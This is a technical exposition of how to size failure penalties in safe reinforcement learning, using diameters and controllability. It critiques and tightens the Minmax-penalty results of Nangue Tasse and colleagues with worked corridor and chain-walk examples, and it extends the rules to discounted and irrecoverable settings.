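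With more rooms, nobody knows an efficient method for solving the same problem. In any set of rooms joined by one-way or two-way doors, where each room also has an exit, a deterministic policy chooses one door or exit per room. Under a proper policy, the robot never enters the same room twice, because it would then repeat its route forever. Conversely, a proper policy can follow any route that visits no room twice, by taking the exit in the last room and in every room off the route. The slowest-policy diameter is therefore the number of rooms on the longest route without repeats.

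Finding this route is the longest simple path problem, which is NP-hard. An efficient algorithm for it would also give efficient algorithms for thousands of other problems for which decades of research have found none, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. Trying every policy is feasible only in tiny environments. The five-cell corridor has 32 deterministic policies, but a 20-by-20 grid with four actions has 4^400, a number with 241 digits.

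Adding a little randomness makes the calculation easy but changes the answer. If every move between rooms has a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking the robot outside instead, all policies are proper and policy iteration works. In the two-room building, policy iteration then gives a diameter of 1,000, because a robot that keeps moving between the rooms takes an average of 1,000 moves to end up outside.

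In their 2024 poster, Nangue Tasse and colleagues state that policy evaluation can learn the diameter and controllability "to convergence", and that estimating the Minmax penalty accurately is NP-hard. These claims are compatible because policy evaluation deals with one policy at a time, so its estimates can converge for every policy even though there are far too many policies to evaluate. The poster gives no proofs. The argument with the rooms supports the idea that the size is hard to compute, but it doesn't prove the claim about the penalty, since there might be a way to find the smallest penalty without finding the diameter first.

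### When the probabilities are unknown

A designer who can run the robot but does not know the probabilities can still measure a given policy by averaging episode lengths. In the corridor, a thousand runs of the always-right policy from cell 1 give an average within about 0.2 steps of the true value 95% of the time. A thousand runs of the always-left policy are accurate to about 6%, but they take more than two million steps in total.

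The SSP-diameter is harder to measure, because the designer doesn't know which policy is fastest. Rosenberg and Mansour run an algorithm that learns to reduce its total cost, charge it 1 per step for L episodes, and multiply the average episode length by ten. The learner is on average no faster than the fastest policy, so the average can be too low only by luck. They show that if

L ≥ 2400 · (D/T)² · log³(4K/δ),

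the result is at least T with probability 1 − δ. Here T is the fastest policy's time from the starting state, D is the SSP-diameter, and K is the total number of episodes, including those after the measurement. With this many episodes, bad luck lowers the average by at most nine tenths of T, which the factor of ten makes up for. A separate condition, that L is at least S²A√D times a squared logarithm, keeps the result from exceeding a constant multiple of D.

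These constants are far too large for practical use. If the robot starts in cell 1 of the corridor, then D = T, and with K = 100 million and δ = 0.05 the measurement needs 28 million episodes. If it starts in cell 5, it needs 22 times as many, more than the total available. The conditions also contain D and T, which the designer is trying to find. Rosenberg and Mansour avoid needing D and T by letting L grow roughly as √K, which is enough once K is large. For smaller K the estimate may be too low or too high, and they only bound the extra cost this causes.

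The SSP-diameter depends on the worst state, so measuring from one starting state is not enough. Chen and Luo (2021), in *Finding the Stochastic Shortest Path with Low Regret*, therefore keep a separate learner for each state. When the agent enters a state it has not yet measured, that state's learner takes over until the episode ends. After L such episodes, where L is 2400 · √(AK) times a cubed logarithm, the algorithm marks the state as known. Nobody has to place the robot in each state by hand, but a state that the agent rarely enters may never collect enough episodes, and it may be the one farthest from the goal. The constants are even worse here, since in the corridor L is smaller than K only if K exceeds 10^17.

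In both papers, the aim is to limit the losses from learning over very many episodes. A designer could use the procedure with a few thousand episodes, but the guarantee would no longer apply.

**With a simulator.** Tarbouriech and colleagues assume a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the designer asks about. It can therefore sample rare states as easily as common ones. Their procedure for bounding the SSP-diameter takes an accuracy ε and works as follows:

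1. Guess that the diameter is at most W = 1.
2. Sample every state and action until the estimated probabilities of the next states are off by at most ε/(2W) in total.
3. Compute the shortest expected times using the most favourable probabilities that are consistent with the samples.
4. If the longest of these times is above W, double W and return to step 2. Otherwise, increase that time slightly and report it.

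The required accuracy depends on W because the agent faces the same errors at every step. If the total error in the probabilities is η, the error in an expected time T can be proportional to η · T².

Step 3 uses favourable probabilities because the samples may miss a rare exit. If the only way out of a state works once in a thousand attempts, 500 samples will miss it about 61% of the time. When they do, the estimated model has no proper policy, and ordinary value iteration never converges.

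With probability at least 1 − δ, the reported number is at least D and at most (1 + 2ε(1 + ε))(1 + ε) · D. For ε = 0.1, it is at most 34% too high. The number of samples grows as

D²ΓSA/ε² + DS²A/ε,

up to constants and logarithms, where Γ is the largest number of possible next states for any action. In the corridor this comes to about 125,000. Anyone who implements the procedure should take the final increase from the proof, which multiplies by factors of 1 + ε that are missing from the printed algorithm. Without them, the result may be too low.

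Chen, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2022) build on this work in *Reaching Goals is Hard*, giving an algorithm that finds a policy whose expected cost is within ε of the best. The number of samples it needs matches the worst-case minimum up to constant and logarithmic factors. When every step costs 1, this number grows as D³SA/ε², so doubling the diameter D requires eight times as many samples.

Chen and colleagues show that the number of samples needed without a simulator can grow exponentially. The number becomes manageable if the agent can always reach the goal directly at a fixed cost, as when an operator can carry a stuck robot there. This is consistent with the results of Rosenberg and Mansour, because their learner may keep changing its policy and has to perform well only on average, whereas Chen and colleagues require the learner to commit to a single good policy.

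Like the SSP-diameter, all these methods assume a single goal and no way to fail. If a designer treats unsafe states as terminal, a learner penalised 1 per step will learn to end the episode as quickly as possible, which may mean repeatedly hitting the nearest wall. This is a good reason to take the measurement in simulation.

Without further assumptions, no finite number of samples can guarantee an upper bound on the slowest-policy diameter. Suppose there is one cell, where moving right always reaches the goal and moving left has never done so in n attempts. If moving left never works, always moving left is an improper policy and the diameter is 1. If it works once in n² attempts on average, the policy is proper and the diameter is n², but all n attempts would still almost certainly fail, so the samples can't reliably distinguish the two cases. Chen and colleagues use a similar construction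 to show that some problems with zero-cost steps cannot be learned from any finite number of samples.

### Bounds that a designer can use

When the size can't be computed exactly, the designer needs to know whether an estimate is too high or too low. An underestimate can make the penalty too small, so the designer usually wants an upper bound.

| Number computed | As an estimate of the fastest policy's time | As an estimate of the slowest policy's time |
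|---|---|---|
| Value iteration from zero, stopped early | Too low | Too low if every policy is proper; otherwise it can grow without limit |
| Exact worst-state time of any one proper policy | Never too low | Never too high |
| Largest U(s) that passes the check for one policy | Never too low | May err either way |
| Largest U(s) that passes the check for every action | Never too low | Never too low |

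A designer can get an upper bound on the SSP-diameter from any controller that reliably finishes. The same controller gives only a lower bound on the slowest-policy diameter. Searching for slower policies can raise this lower bound, but the designer still will not know how far it is below the true value.

An upper bound on the slowest-policy diameter must hold for every proper policy. The check for every action is the easiest way to prove such a bound when each step has a known minimum chance of ending the episode. For example, if the robot's battery has at least a 1/500 chance of failing at every step, which ends the episode, U = 500 passes the check in every state. A fixed time limit on the episode also gives a bound.

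In a deterministic environment, a proper policy visits no state twice, so the number of non-absorbing states is an upper bound. One-way doors can tighten this bound. Suppose a building has three wings of 20 rooms each, and one-way doors lead from the first wing to either of the other two. The robot can visit at most two wings, so the bound falls from 60 to 40. In general, the designer can group rooms that the robot can travel between in both directions, then find the chain of groups with the most rooms. The chain is easy to find because the robot can never return to a group it has left.

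If moves are random but every possible transition has a probability of at least q, an agent following a deterministic proper policy has at least a q^S chance of finishing within any S steps. The slowest-policy diameter is then at most S/q^S. In the corridor this gives 5/0.2^5 = 15,625, about seven times the true 2,265. With ten cells it gives about 98 million, or 42 times the true value. The designer must also know q from the robot's design or physics, since samples alone cannot rule out a transition rarer than any seen so far. Bounds this loose are of little use in large environments, and the practical algorithm of Nangue Tasse and colleagues uses the agent's value estimates instead of the diameter.

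## Turning size into a penalty

Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2023) calculate the penalty by multiplying the range of the rewards by the size of the environment and dividing by controllability. The division is needed because a penalty affects the agent only through the probability of failure.

### Controllability

Write F^π(s) for the probability that an agent starting in state s and following policy π ends in an unsafe state. To compare two policies, we find the state where these probabilities differ most. Controllability is the smallest such difference over all pairs of deterministic proper policies:

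C = min over pairs π₁ ≠ π₂ of max over states s of |F^π₁(s) − F^π₂(s)|.

In the chain-walk, an agent that chooses a1 in s0 fails with probability p, and one that chooses a2 fails with probability 1 − p. From s2 the agent always reaches the goal eventually, so the two policies differ only in s0, and C = |1 − 2p|. C is 1 when p = 0, because the agent's choice then decides the outcome, and 0.2 when p = 0.4. When p = 0.5, the two actions have the same effect, so C is 0.

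A small controllability is hard to measure by experiment. When p = 0.49, the two actions fail 49% and 51% of the time, a difference of 0.02. A designer would have to try each action nearly 5,000 times before the margin of error on that difference fell to 0.02.

### The formula and its proof

Nangue Tasse and colleagues set the reward for entering an unsafe state just below

min{R_min, (R_min − R_max) · D/C},

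where R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest ordinary rewards for a step and D is the slowest-policy diameter. Since the agent receives −P on entering an unsafe state, P has to exceed both −R_min and

(R_max − R_min) · D/C.

To prove that such a penalty is large enough, assume that the range from R_min to R_max includes 0 and that every unsafe state carries the same penalty. Let σ be a safest policy, and let π be any proper policy that is not a safest one. Write G^π(s) for the total ordinary reward that π can expect from s, counting 0 for a step into an unsafe state. The value of π is then

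V^π(s) = G^π(s) − P · F^π(s).

The proof compares the two policies as follows:

1. The policy π takes at most D steps on average, and no step earns more than R_max, so G^π(s) is at most R_max · D.
2. The policy σ also takes at most D steps on average, and no step earns less than R_min, so G^σ(s) is at least R_min · D.
3. By following π instead of σ, the agent therefore gains at most (R_max − R_min) · D in ordinary reward.
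4. In every state, σ is at least as safe as π. In at least one state, the difference in failure probability is C or more, so the extra risk costs the agent at least P · C there.
5. If P · C is greater than (R_max − R_min) · D, then π has a lower value than σ in that state. An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state, so π is not optimal.

One state is enough for the last step, which is why the definition of C looks for the state where two policies differ most.

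The proof also assumes that a single policy is safest from every state. We can show that one exists by giving every ordinary step a penalty of 1 and letting P grow without limit. For each P, some deterministic proper policy is optimal from every state. There are only finitely many of these policies, so at least one is optimal for arbitrarily large values of P. That policy is safest from every state, because if another proper policy had a lower failure probability from some state, a large enough P would make the other policy better there.

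The guarantee still holds if the designer overestimates D or underestimates C, because either error makes the penalty larger than the formula requires. For example, suppose rewards lie between −1 and 0, no proper policy takes more than 500 steps on average, and C is at least 0.1. A penalty above 5,000 is then sufficient, even if the true diameter is 60.

The penalty must be the same at every unsafe state. The theorem in the 2023 paper allows different penalties, provided that each exceeds the formula's value, but this condition doesn't guarantee that the optimal policy is the safest one. Suppose an agent makes one decision, after which the episode ends. One action fails with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.5, and they lead to different unsafe states. Here D = 1 and C = 0.4, so with rewards between −1 and 0 the formula gives 2.5. If the penalties are 100 for the first unsafe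 state and 3 for the second, and an ordinary step has a reward of −1, the first action has an expected return of −10.9 and the second −2. The optimal policy therefore chooses the second action, even though it fails five times as often.

### Testing the formula on the chain-walk

The chain-walk is small enough that we can compare the formula's penalty with the penalty actually needed. For p up to 0.5, its slowest-policy diameter is 2, so with rewards between −1 and 0 the formula gives a penalty of 2/(1 − 2p).

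In the original task, where every ordinary step costs 1, both actions in s0 lead to the same two outcomes with different probabilities. The agent may land in s1 and pay P. Otherwise it lands in s2, having paid 1 for the step, and pays another 1/(1 − p) on average to reach the goal. The optimal policy chooses whichever action makes the cheaper outcome more likely, so it chooses the safer action when

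P > 1 + 1/(1 − p).

This threshold does not depend on controllability. As the two actions become more alike, the penalty has less effect on the choice between them, but the benefit of failing shrinks in the same proportion.

Controllability matters when the rewards treat the two actions differently. Suppose a1 means braking, and the designer charges for the energy used. Reaching s2 with a1 then costs 1, while reaching it with a2 costs nothing. If each step in s2 also costs 1, these are the rewards between −1 and 0 that favour the risky action most. The ordinary costs from s0 add up to 2 − p for a1 and p/(1 − p) for a2, and the penalty must exceed

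(2 − p − p/(1 − p)) / (1 − 2p).

This is the Minmax penalty for the range, since a penalty above it works for any rewards between −1 and 0.

| p | Controllability | Threshold in the original task | Threshold for the worst rewards in the range | The 2023 formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.11 | 2.24 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.33 | 2.83 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.67 | 4.67 | 10 |

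The formula always gives a sufficient penalty, but at p = 0.4 that penalty is more than twice the Minmax penalty and almost four times the threshold of the original task. The excess comes from the first two steps of the proof, which assume that the safest policy incurs the full cost of two steps and the riskier policy incurs none. The safer action leads to s1 in 40% of episodes, where the penalty replaces the cost of that step, so its ordinary cost is only 1.6. The riskier action leads to s2 in 40% of episodes and has an average cost of 0.67. The riskier action therefore saves 0.93 rather than 2. Dividing by the controllability of 0.2 gives 4.67 rather than 10.

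The gap widens as p approaches 0.5. At p = 0.49, the threshold is 2.96 in the original task and 27.5 for the worst rewards, while the formula gives 100. Each of these penalties is meant to make the agent choose a 49% failure rate over a 51% one.

### Smaller penalties can work too

The second half of the theorem in the 2023 paper is false. Nangue Tasse and colleagues claim that if the penalty is smaller than the formula's value, the optimal policy is unsafe whatever the task rewards are. But at p = 0.4, a penalty of 5, half the formula's value, makes the safer action optimal for all rewards between −1 and 0. If all ordinary rewards are 0, any positive penalty makes the safer action optimal.

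The formula gives a bound on the penalty needed, and that bound is not always reached. A penalty just below it fails only if two conditions hold in the same state. From that state, the riskier policy must earn R_max on every step for D steps, or stop early if R_max is 0, while the safest policy earns R_min for D steps. The two policies must also differ in safety by only C there. In the chain-walk, both conditions hold when p = 0, which is why the first row of the table has the same threshold in every column.

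One of the paper's experiments contradicts the claim. Nangue Tasse and colleagues computed optimal policies for the chain-walk with the full formula, with D alone and with 1/C alone, and found that 1/C alone gave safe policies when p was close to 0.5. For p up to 0.5, this penalty is half the full formula, so by their theorem it should have failed. By the threshold for the original task, 1/C is sufficient when p is between about 0.29 and 0.63, except at p = 0.5, where C is 0 and the choice of action makes no difference.

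With the diameter D alone as the penalty, they found unsafe policies even when p was close to 1, where D is close to the full formula. They suggest that controllability may be more important than the diameter when designing safe agents. The experiment gives little support for this, because for p above 0.5 the diameter is 1/(1 − p) and the threshold is 1 + 1/(1 − p), so a penalty equal to the diameter is exactly 1 below the threshold. At p = 0.9, the penalty has to exceed 11, the diameter is 10, and the formula gives 12.5. Adding slightly more than 1 to the diameter would make every optimal policy safe without using controllability.

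### Which policies to compare

The printed definition of controllability gives the wrong answer in most environments, including the chain-walk. In the chain-walk, the agent has two actions in s0 and two in s2, so there are four deterministic policies. The two actions in s2 have the same effect, so policies that differ only in s2 have the same failure probability from every state. The minimum over all pairs of policies is therefore 0, which makes the formula infinite for every p.

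Nangue Tasse and colleagues avoid this by treating only two of the four policies as relevant, but they give no general rule for deciding which ones are. The problem is common, because a robot often has two equally safe ways around a table. They also state that a deterministic task has a controllability of 1, which conflicts with their definition when the task has two safe routes to the goal.

The proof shows how to repair the definition. It only ever compares a safest policy with a policy that is not a safest one, so no other pairs need to count. Write F*(s) for the lowest failure probability that any proper policy can achieve from s. Controllability then becomes

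C = min over policies π that are not safest of max over states s of [F^π(s) − F*(s)].

In the chain-walk, this gives |1 − 2p| for every p below 1 except 0.5. At p = 0.5, all policies are equally safe, so there is nothing to compare and any penalty works. In a deterministic environment, every failure probability is 0 or 1, so the failure probability of any policy that is not safest must differ from F* by 1 in some state. This gives C = 1, which matches the paper.

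The repaired C is always positive, because there are finitely many policies and every policy that is not safest has a failure probability above F* in at least one state. A finite penalty therefore exists if the environment has finitely many states and actions and at least one proper policy, but it may be very large. In the corridor where each attempt to move right has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking the robot, the least risky alternative to always moving left is to move right only in the last cell. This policy fails with a probability of about 0.00125. With rewards between −1 and 0, the formula gives a penalty of about 1.8 million.

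### Why the reward range must include zero

A designer who gives every step a reward of −1 might enter R_min = R_max = −1 in the formula. The range then has a width of 0, so the second term vanishes and the formula gives a penalty of 1, which is half of what the chain-walk needs when p = 0.

The error comes from ignoring the steps after the episode ends. An agent that fails early receives 0 on each step it avoids, which is more than −1. The first step of the proof is therefore invalid when R_max is negative. An agent that receives −1 per step has a higher total after one step than after D steps, so R_max · D is no longer an upper limit on its total reward.

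The paper gets the right answer for the chain-walk because it includes in the range the reward of 0 that an agent receives for each step in an absorbing state. The formula itself does not indicate that the designer needs to include this 0.

The same mistake is possible with positive rewards. Suppose every ordinary step earns 1, and the agent can either reach a safe goal in one step or take a ten-step walk that ends in an unsafe state. The safe choice earns 1 and the walk earns 9 − P, so P must exceed 8 to make the safe choice better. With R_min = R_max = 1, the formula gives P = 0. If the designer extends the reward range to include 0, the formula gives P = 10, which is enough.

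Extending the range also simplifies the formula. Since D is at least 1 and C is at most 1, (R_max − R_min) · D/C can then never be smaller than −R_min. The designer can drop the first term of the minimum and use

P > (R_max − R_min) · D/C.

A designer who subtracts the penalty from the ordinary reward, instead of replacing that reward, has to add R_max to P.

### How the claim changed

In their 2023 paper, Nangue Tasse and colleagues call the formula's value the "Minmax penalty" and present it as the exact boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. The page that accompanies their code also describes it as a "strict upperbound" on the reward at unsafe states.

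Nangue Tasse and colleagues correct this in their 2024 poster. They give the name to the smallest sufficient penalty itself and use the diameter and controllability only to bound it from above and below. In the chain-walk, the new definition corresponds to the column for the worst rewards, and the old formula becomes an upper limit on the size of the penalty.

The poster states its bounds as rewards, which can be confusing. A reward of −10 is lower than a reward of −4 but is the larger penalty, so the poster's "lower-bound penalty" is the larger of the two penalties. It is also the one a cautious designer should use. The poster's practical algorithm estimates this bound from the values the agent learns.

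By 2026, the emphasis had moved further from an exact formula. In the abstract of *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, Nangue Tasse and colleagues propose using the difference between the agent's highest and lowest estimated state values as the penalty. They support this rule with experiments and do not claim that it gives the smallest safe penalty. This difference corresponds to (R_max − R_min) · D in the old formula, so the rule does not divide by C. Omitting that division has no effect in a deterministic environment, but where C is small, the proof above no longer guarantees the safest behaviour.

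### A tighter rule for tasks without positive rewards

A small change to the proof removes the slowest-policy diameter from the formula for the many tasks in which no ordinary step earns a positive reward. In these tasks, a riskier policy can avoid some negative rewards but can't earn positive ones, so G^π(s) is at most 0 however long the riskier policy takes.

This leaves only the cost of the safest policy to limit. When several policies are safest, we may choose any of them for the comparison, and the best choice is the fastest. Define

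D_safe = max over states s of min over safest policies π of T^π(s),

where T^π(s) is again the expected number of steps to an absorbing state. If no ordinary step costs more than c_max, the riskier policy saves at most c_max · D_safe. The penalty is therefore large enough if

P > c_max · D_safe/C.

D_safe is never larger than the slowest-policy diameter and may be much smaller. In the corridor with hatches, it equals the SSP-diameter. Opening a hatch always causes failure, so C = 1 and the rule gives 7.78, exactly the value the penalty must exceed. But in the corridor where moving right can break the robot, the one safest policy is also the slowest, so the rule brings no improvement. It also brings none in the chain-walk for p up to 0.5, where D_safe and the slowest-policy diameter are both 2.

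D_safe is also easy to compute if the designer knows the transition probabilities:

1. Find the highest probability of reaching a safe goal from each state. Value iteration does this by starting with 1 at safe goals and 0 everywhere else, then repeatedly giving each non-absorbing state the highest expected value that any action offers. Subtracting the results from 1 gives F*(s).
2. For each state and action, calculate how much the failure probability rises if the agent takes that action once and then behaves as safely as possible: Δ(s, a) = Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) · F*(s′) − F*(s).
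3. Delete every action for which Δ is positive.
4. Charge 1 per step and find the fastest policy that uses only the remaining actions. Its expected time from the worst state is D_safe.

An agent that waits forever avoids every unsafe state, but it also never reaches a safe goal, so waiting doesn't cause a problem for the first step. Any proper policy that uses only the remaining actions is a safest policy.

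These steps also give a substitute for the controllability C. According to Nangue Tasse and colleagues, calculating C requires the failure probabilities of all proper policies, which is impractical in a large environment. But a policy that is not safest must use a deleted action in some state, and from that state its failure probability exceeds F* by at least that action's Δ. The smallest positive Δ, written δ, is therefore at most C, so a designer can use δ instead and still have a sufficient penalty. In the chain-walk the two are equal, and in the corridor where moving right can break the robot, δ is 0.001 while C is 0.00125.

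With computed probabilities, a very small Δ may be only a rounding error, and dividing by it would give an absurd penalty. In that case the designer can settle for a slightly weaker guarantee. An optimal policy has at least the value of a safest one in every state, so whatever extra penalty it expects to pay, it must save at least as much in ordinary costs. For any P, its failure probability is therefore higher than F* by at most

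c_max · D_safe/P.

If steps cost at most 1 and D_safe is 50, a penalty of 10,000 keeps the failure probability within half a percentage point of the lowest possible from every starting state. This calculation doesn't use the controllability C. C is needed only to guarantee that the failure probability is exactly the lowest possible, because any excess smaller than C must be zero.

### Rewards for success

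Many tasks pay a bonus for reaching the goal, so their rewards are not all negative. The tighter rule still applies if the bonus b is the same at every safe goal, because we can subtract b from every final reward without changing the order of the proper policies. The reward for success then becomes zero or negative, and the reward for failure becomes −(P + b). The condition is then

P + b > c_max · D_safe/C.

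The tighter rule's penalty can be much smaller. Suppose a robot in a gridworld without slips earns 1 at the goal and loses 0.1 on all other steps, as in the lava gridworld, and the fastest safe route from the worst cell takes 20 steps. The 2023 formula multiplies a reward range of 1.1 by a diameter of at least 20, so the penalty is at least 22. Under the tighter rule, P + 1 must exceed 0.1 · 20 = 2, so any penalty above 1 is enough.

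If the safe goals have different bonuses, the designer can subtract the largest one. The fastest safest policy may lead to the goal with the smallest bonus, so the designer has to add the difference between the largest and smallest bonuses to c_max · D_safe before dividing by C.

Positive rewards during the episode are harder to deal with, because a risky policy can collect more of them by taking longer. In the earlier example of the ten-step walk, D_safe is 9, from the first state of the walk, where the agent no longer has a choice, but a walk of a thousand steps would need a far larger penalty even if the decision itself stayed the same. In general, it is enough that

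P > (R_max · D + |R_min| · D_safe)/C,

where R_max is at least 0 and R_min at most 0. The slowest-policy diameter now multiplies only the positive part of the range. A designer who wants to keep it out of the calculation altogether can reward progress through lower step costs and pay a single bonus at the end.

### When the rewards are already fixed

All these rules give one penalty for a whole range of rewards. A designer who has already chosen the rewards, and knows the transition probabilities, can find the exact threshold for that task instead. After deleting the unsafe actions as before, they find the policy with the lowest ordinary cost among those that remain. Write L(s) for this policy's expected cost from s, leaving out any penalties, and c(s, a) for the expected ordinary cost of one step. For every deleted action, the penalty must satisfy

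P > [L(s) − c(s, a) − Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) · L(s′)] / Δ(s, a).

The numerator is what the agent saves by taking the risky action once and then returning to the best safest policy. The denominator is the extra risk it takes. If every deleted action satisfies the inequality, then by Bellman's equation no optimal policy uses one. If the penalty is below the right-hand side for even one action, taking that action improves on the best safest policy, so the optimal policy is not safest.

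In the chain-walk with p = 0.4, the only deleted action is a2 in s0. The expected ordinary cost from s0 is 1.6 under the safest policy. Taking a2 costs 0.4 for the step and 0.67 afterwards, so the agent saves 0.53 but increases its failure probability by 0.2. The ratio of the saving to the increase is 2.67, as in the table. In the corridor where moving right can break the robot and each step costs 1, moving right in the last cell has the largest ratio, about 1.28 million, compared with 1.8 million from the formula.

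A designer with a model this accurate could forbid the deleted actions instead of setting a penalty. The calculation is more useful when the model is a rough version of the environment in which the agent will learn, such as a coarse grid that represents a real building. The designer can then use the ratios to find which states and actions determine the penalty, and so which probabilities to measure most carefully. In the corridor, the designer should first measure how often moving right in the last cell breaks the robot. If the true rate is one in two thousand instead of one in a thousand, the penalty has to be twice as large.

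## Discounted problems, time limits and dead ends

The rules for the penalty assume that every reward counts equally and that the agent can always bring the task to an end. Discounting breaks the first assumption because it multiplies a reward t steps later by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. Other tasks stop at a fixed time, or contain places where the agent can get stuck forever. A designer can adapt the rules to each case, but this also changes the guarantee.

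### Discounting as a chance of stopping

Suppose the episode stops with probability 1 − γ after every step and otherwise continues unchanged. The agent collects a reward t steps ahead only if the episode has not stopped by then, which has probability γ^t. Its expected undiscounted total reward therefore equals the expected discounted total in the original task. Hansen (2012), in *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, calls this a well-known reduction. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) relies on the same interpretation of γ for agents that must reach a target while avoiding hazards.

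Every policy in the converted task is proper, because the episode is sure to stop eventually. Hansen notes that if nothing else ends the episode, the expected number of steps is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). The slowest-policy diameter is therefore at most 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999.

Discounting can greatly reduce an environment's measured size. In the five-cell corridor, the slowest policy takes 2,265 steps without discounting and 96 with γ = 0.99, while the fastest policy barely changes, from 7.78 to 7.47. In the ten-cell corridor, the slowest policy goes from 2.33 million steps to fewer than 100. The designer also doesn't need to search for the slowest proper policy, because 1/(1 − γ) is an upper bound on the discounted step count in any environment.

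The proof of the rule P > (R_max − R_min) · D/C still works with D = 1/(1 − γ), but the penalty now multiplies the discounted risk, which is the probability that the agent fails before the artificial stop. A failure t steps later counts only γ^t as much, so at γ = 0.99, a failure 69 steps later counts half as much.

A policy with the lowest discounted risk may fail more often than necessary. Suppose one route has a 10% chance of failure on the first step, and another has a 20% chance of failure 100 steps later. At γ = 0.99 the discounted risk of the second route is 0.2 · 0.99^100, or about 7%, so it looks safer. Raising the penalty only strengthens the preference for it. Raising γ to 0.999 solves the problem, because the discounted risk of the second route is then 18%.

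Controllability must also be measured in discounted risk, which can make it much smaller. If failure is unavoidable, two policies may differ only in when they fail, and at γ = 0.99 delaying failure by one step lowers the discounted risk by 1%.

Discounting distorts the probability of success in the same way. In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that a success after T steps adds only γ^T to the agent's estimate. At γ = 0.99, an agent that is certain to arrive safely after 500 steps has an estimate below 1%. They correct for this by dividing by the average of γ^T over successful runs, and say that tuning γ alone cannot remove the effect. This holds if tasks can be arbitrarily long, though a larger γ does help for a given task. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which minimizes discounted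 violations, proves that if the agent can reach a region where it can avoid all further violations, the optimal policy reaches such a region once γ is close enough to 1.

Discounted risk is reasonable to minimize in two situations. One is a task that never ends. Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions*, observe that a system exposed to some risk indefinitely may eventually fail with probability 1 from most states, so the probability of ever failing is not very informative. A robot that fails on average once in 1,000 steps and one that fails once in 10,000 are both certain to fail eventually, but at γ = 0.99 their discounted risks are about 9% and 1%.

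The other case is a task where the agent can avoid failure completely. A discounted risk of zero means that the agent never fails, even late in the task. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* proves a matching result that, under a given policy, the discounted value of safe arrival is positive exactly when the probability of safe arrival is positive.

A designer who wants the undiscounted probability can also change where the discount applies. *RECREG* (2026) uses "eventual discounting", which discounts only at the states that count as violations, so the steps before the first violation don't reduce the penalty for it. The paper proves that the optimal policy is maximally safe.

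Hansen describes another disadvantage of discounting. A policy that never reaches the goal has a finite cost, so it may be optimal. If waiting costs 1 per step and finishing costs 150, an agent that doesn't discount finishes. At γ = 0.99, waiting forever costs 100, so the agent waits.

### When failure becomes unavoidable

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) show in *Safe Value Functions* that some finite penalty is always large enough in a deterministic discounted task. Thomas, Luo and Ma calculate such a penalty in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* for tasks where failure happens soon after it becomes unavoidable.

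If a car approaching a pedestrian is too close and too fast, it will hit the pedestrian even if the driver brakes immediately. Such a state is irrecoverable, meaning that the agent has not failed yet but every sequence of actions leads to failure. A safe state is one from which the agent can avoid failure forever.

In their model, failure doesn't end the costs. The agent stays in the unsafe state and pays a fixed cost at every later step. They call this cost C, but we will write M, since C already stands for controllability. The rule for M follows from comparing a safe action with an unsafe one:

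1. Suppose that after choosing the unsafe action, the agent collects at most H more ordinary rewards, including the one for that action. Each is at most r_max, and then the agent pays M forever. Its discounted total is at most [r_max · (1 − γ^H) − M · γ^H] / (1 − γ).
2. After the safe action, the agent can stay safe forever and receive at least r_min per step. Its best discounted total is at least r_min / (1 − γ).
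3. The safe action is therefore better if

M > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

Thomas, Luo and Ma define H as the longest time from an irrecoverable state to failure. Their proof leaves out the step on which the agent enters that state, so anyone who measures H their way should add 1 before using the formula.

For rewards between 0 and 1, the formula gives the following values. The last two columns show M as an equivalent single penalty, M/(1 − γ), applied on the first step after failure.

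| H | M per step, γ = 0.99 | Single payment, γ = 0.99 | Single payment, γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 10.6 | 10.1 |
| 100 | 1.73 | 173 | 105 |
| 500 | 151 | 15,120 | 649 |

The required penalty rises exponentially with H because the agent discounts the penalty by γ^H when it makes the fatal choice. As γ approaches 1, the required one-time penalty approaches H, the most reward the agent can earn before it fails. Discounting limits how much an agent can gain over a long episode, but it also weakens the penalty, and for H = 500 the second effect is much larger.

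Unlike a diameter, which depends on how long the agent may take to finish the task, H depends on how long the agent can postpone a failure it can no longer prevent. A car that brakes from 20 metres per second at 5 metres per second squared stops in 4 seconds, or 40 steps if the agent makes ten decisions per second. If a collision is unavoidable, it happens within those 40 steps, so M has to be about 0.5 whether the road is one kilometre long or a thousand.

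The length of the road doesn't matter because the agent can't escape ordinary costs by failing. If rewards lie between −1 and 0, for example, the formula gives M = 1.11 for H = 10. This is slightly more than the highest ordinary cost of 1, so failure is worse than any safe way of continuing, no matter how long it lasts.

A small environment can still have a large H. Suppose a robot locks itself in a room where its battery will run out after 5,000 steps, and an empty battery counts as failure. At γ = 0.99, M would have to be about 7 × 10^21. If the designer can recognize the locked room and count entering it as failure, H falls to 1 and M to 0.01.

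Thomas, Luo and Ma sketch an extension to random environments, in which an action is unacceptable if its lowest achievable probability of failure is at least p. They assume that after any unacceptable action, the agent fails within H steps with probability at least q. In their condition on M, the divisor is then qγ^H − p, which plays the same role as controllability.

This number has to be positive, but they also state that q can never exceed p, which would make it negative. In that case, if r_max is non-negative, no penalty is large enough. The extension can work only if there is a gap in risk between acceptable and unacceptable actions. For instance, suppose every action's risk within ten steps is either below 1% or at least 50%. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the condition then gives M = 1.24, compared with 0.11 in the deterministic case.

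Thomas, Luo and Ma built an algorithm that learns a model of the environment and trains the policy partly on short simulated runs. After each episode it recalculates M from the highest and lowest rewards seen so far. They tested it on four simulated robots (a hopper, a half-cheetah, an ant and a humanoid) that earn rewards for moving forward. The cheetah fails if its head touches the ground, and the others fail if they fall over. They used γ = 0.99 and H = 10 in all experiments and ran each algorithm with five random seeds.

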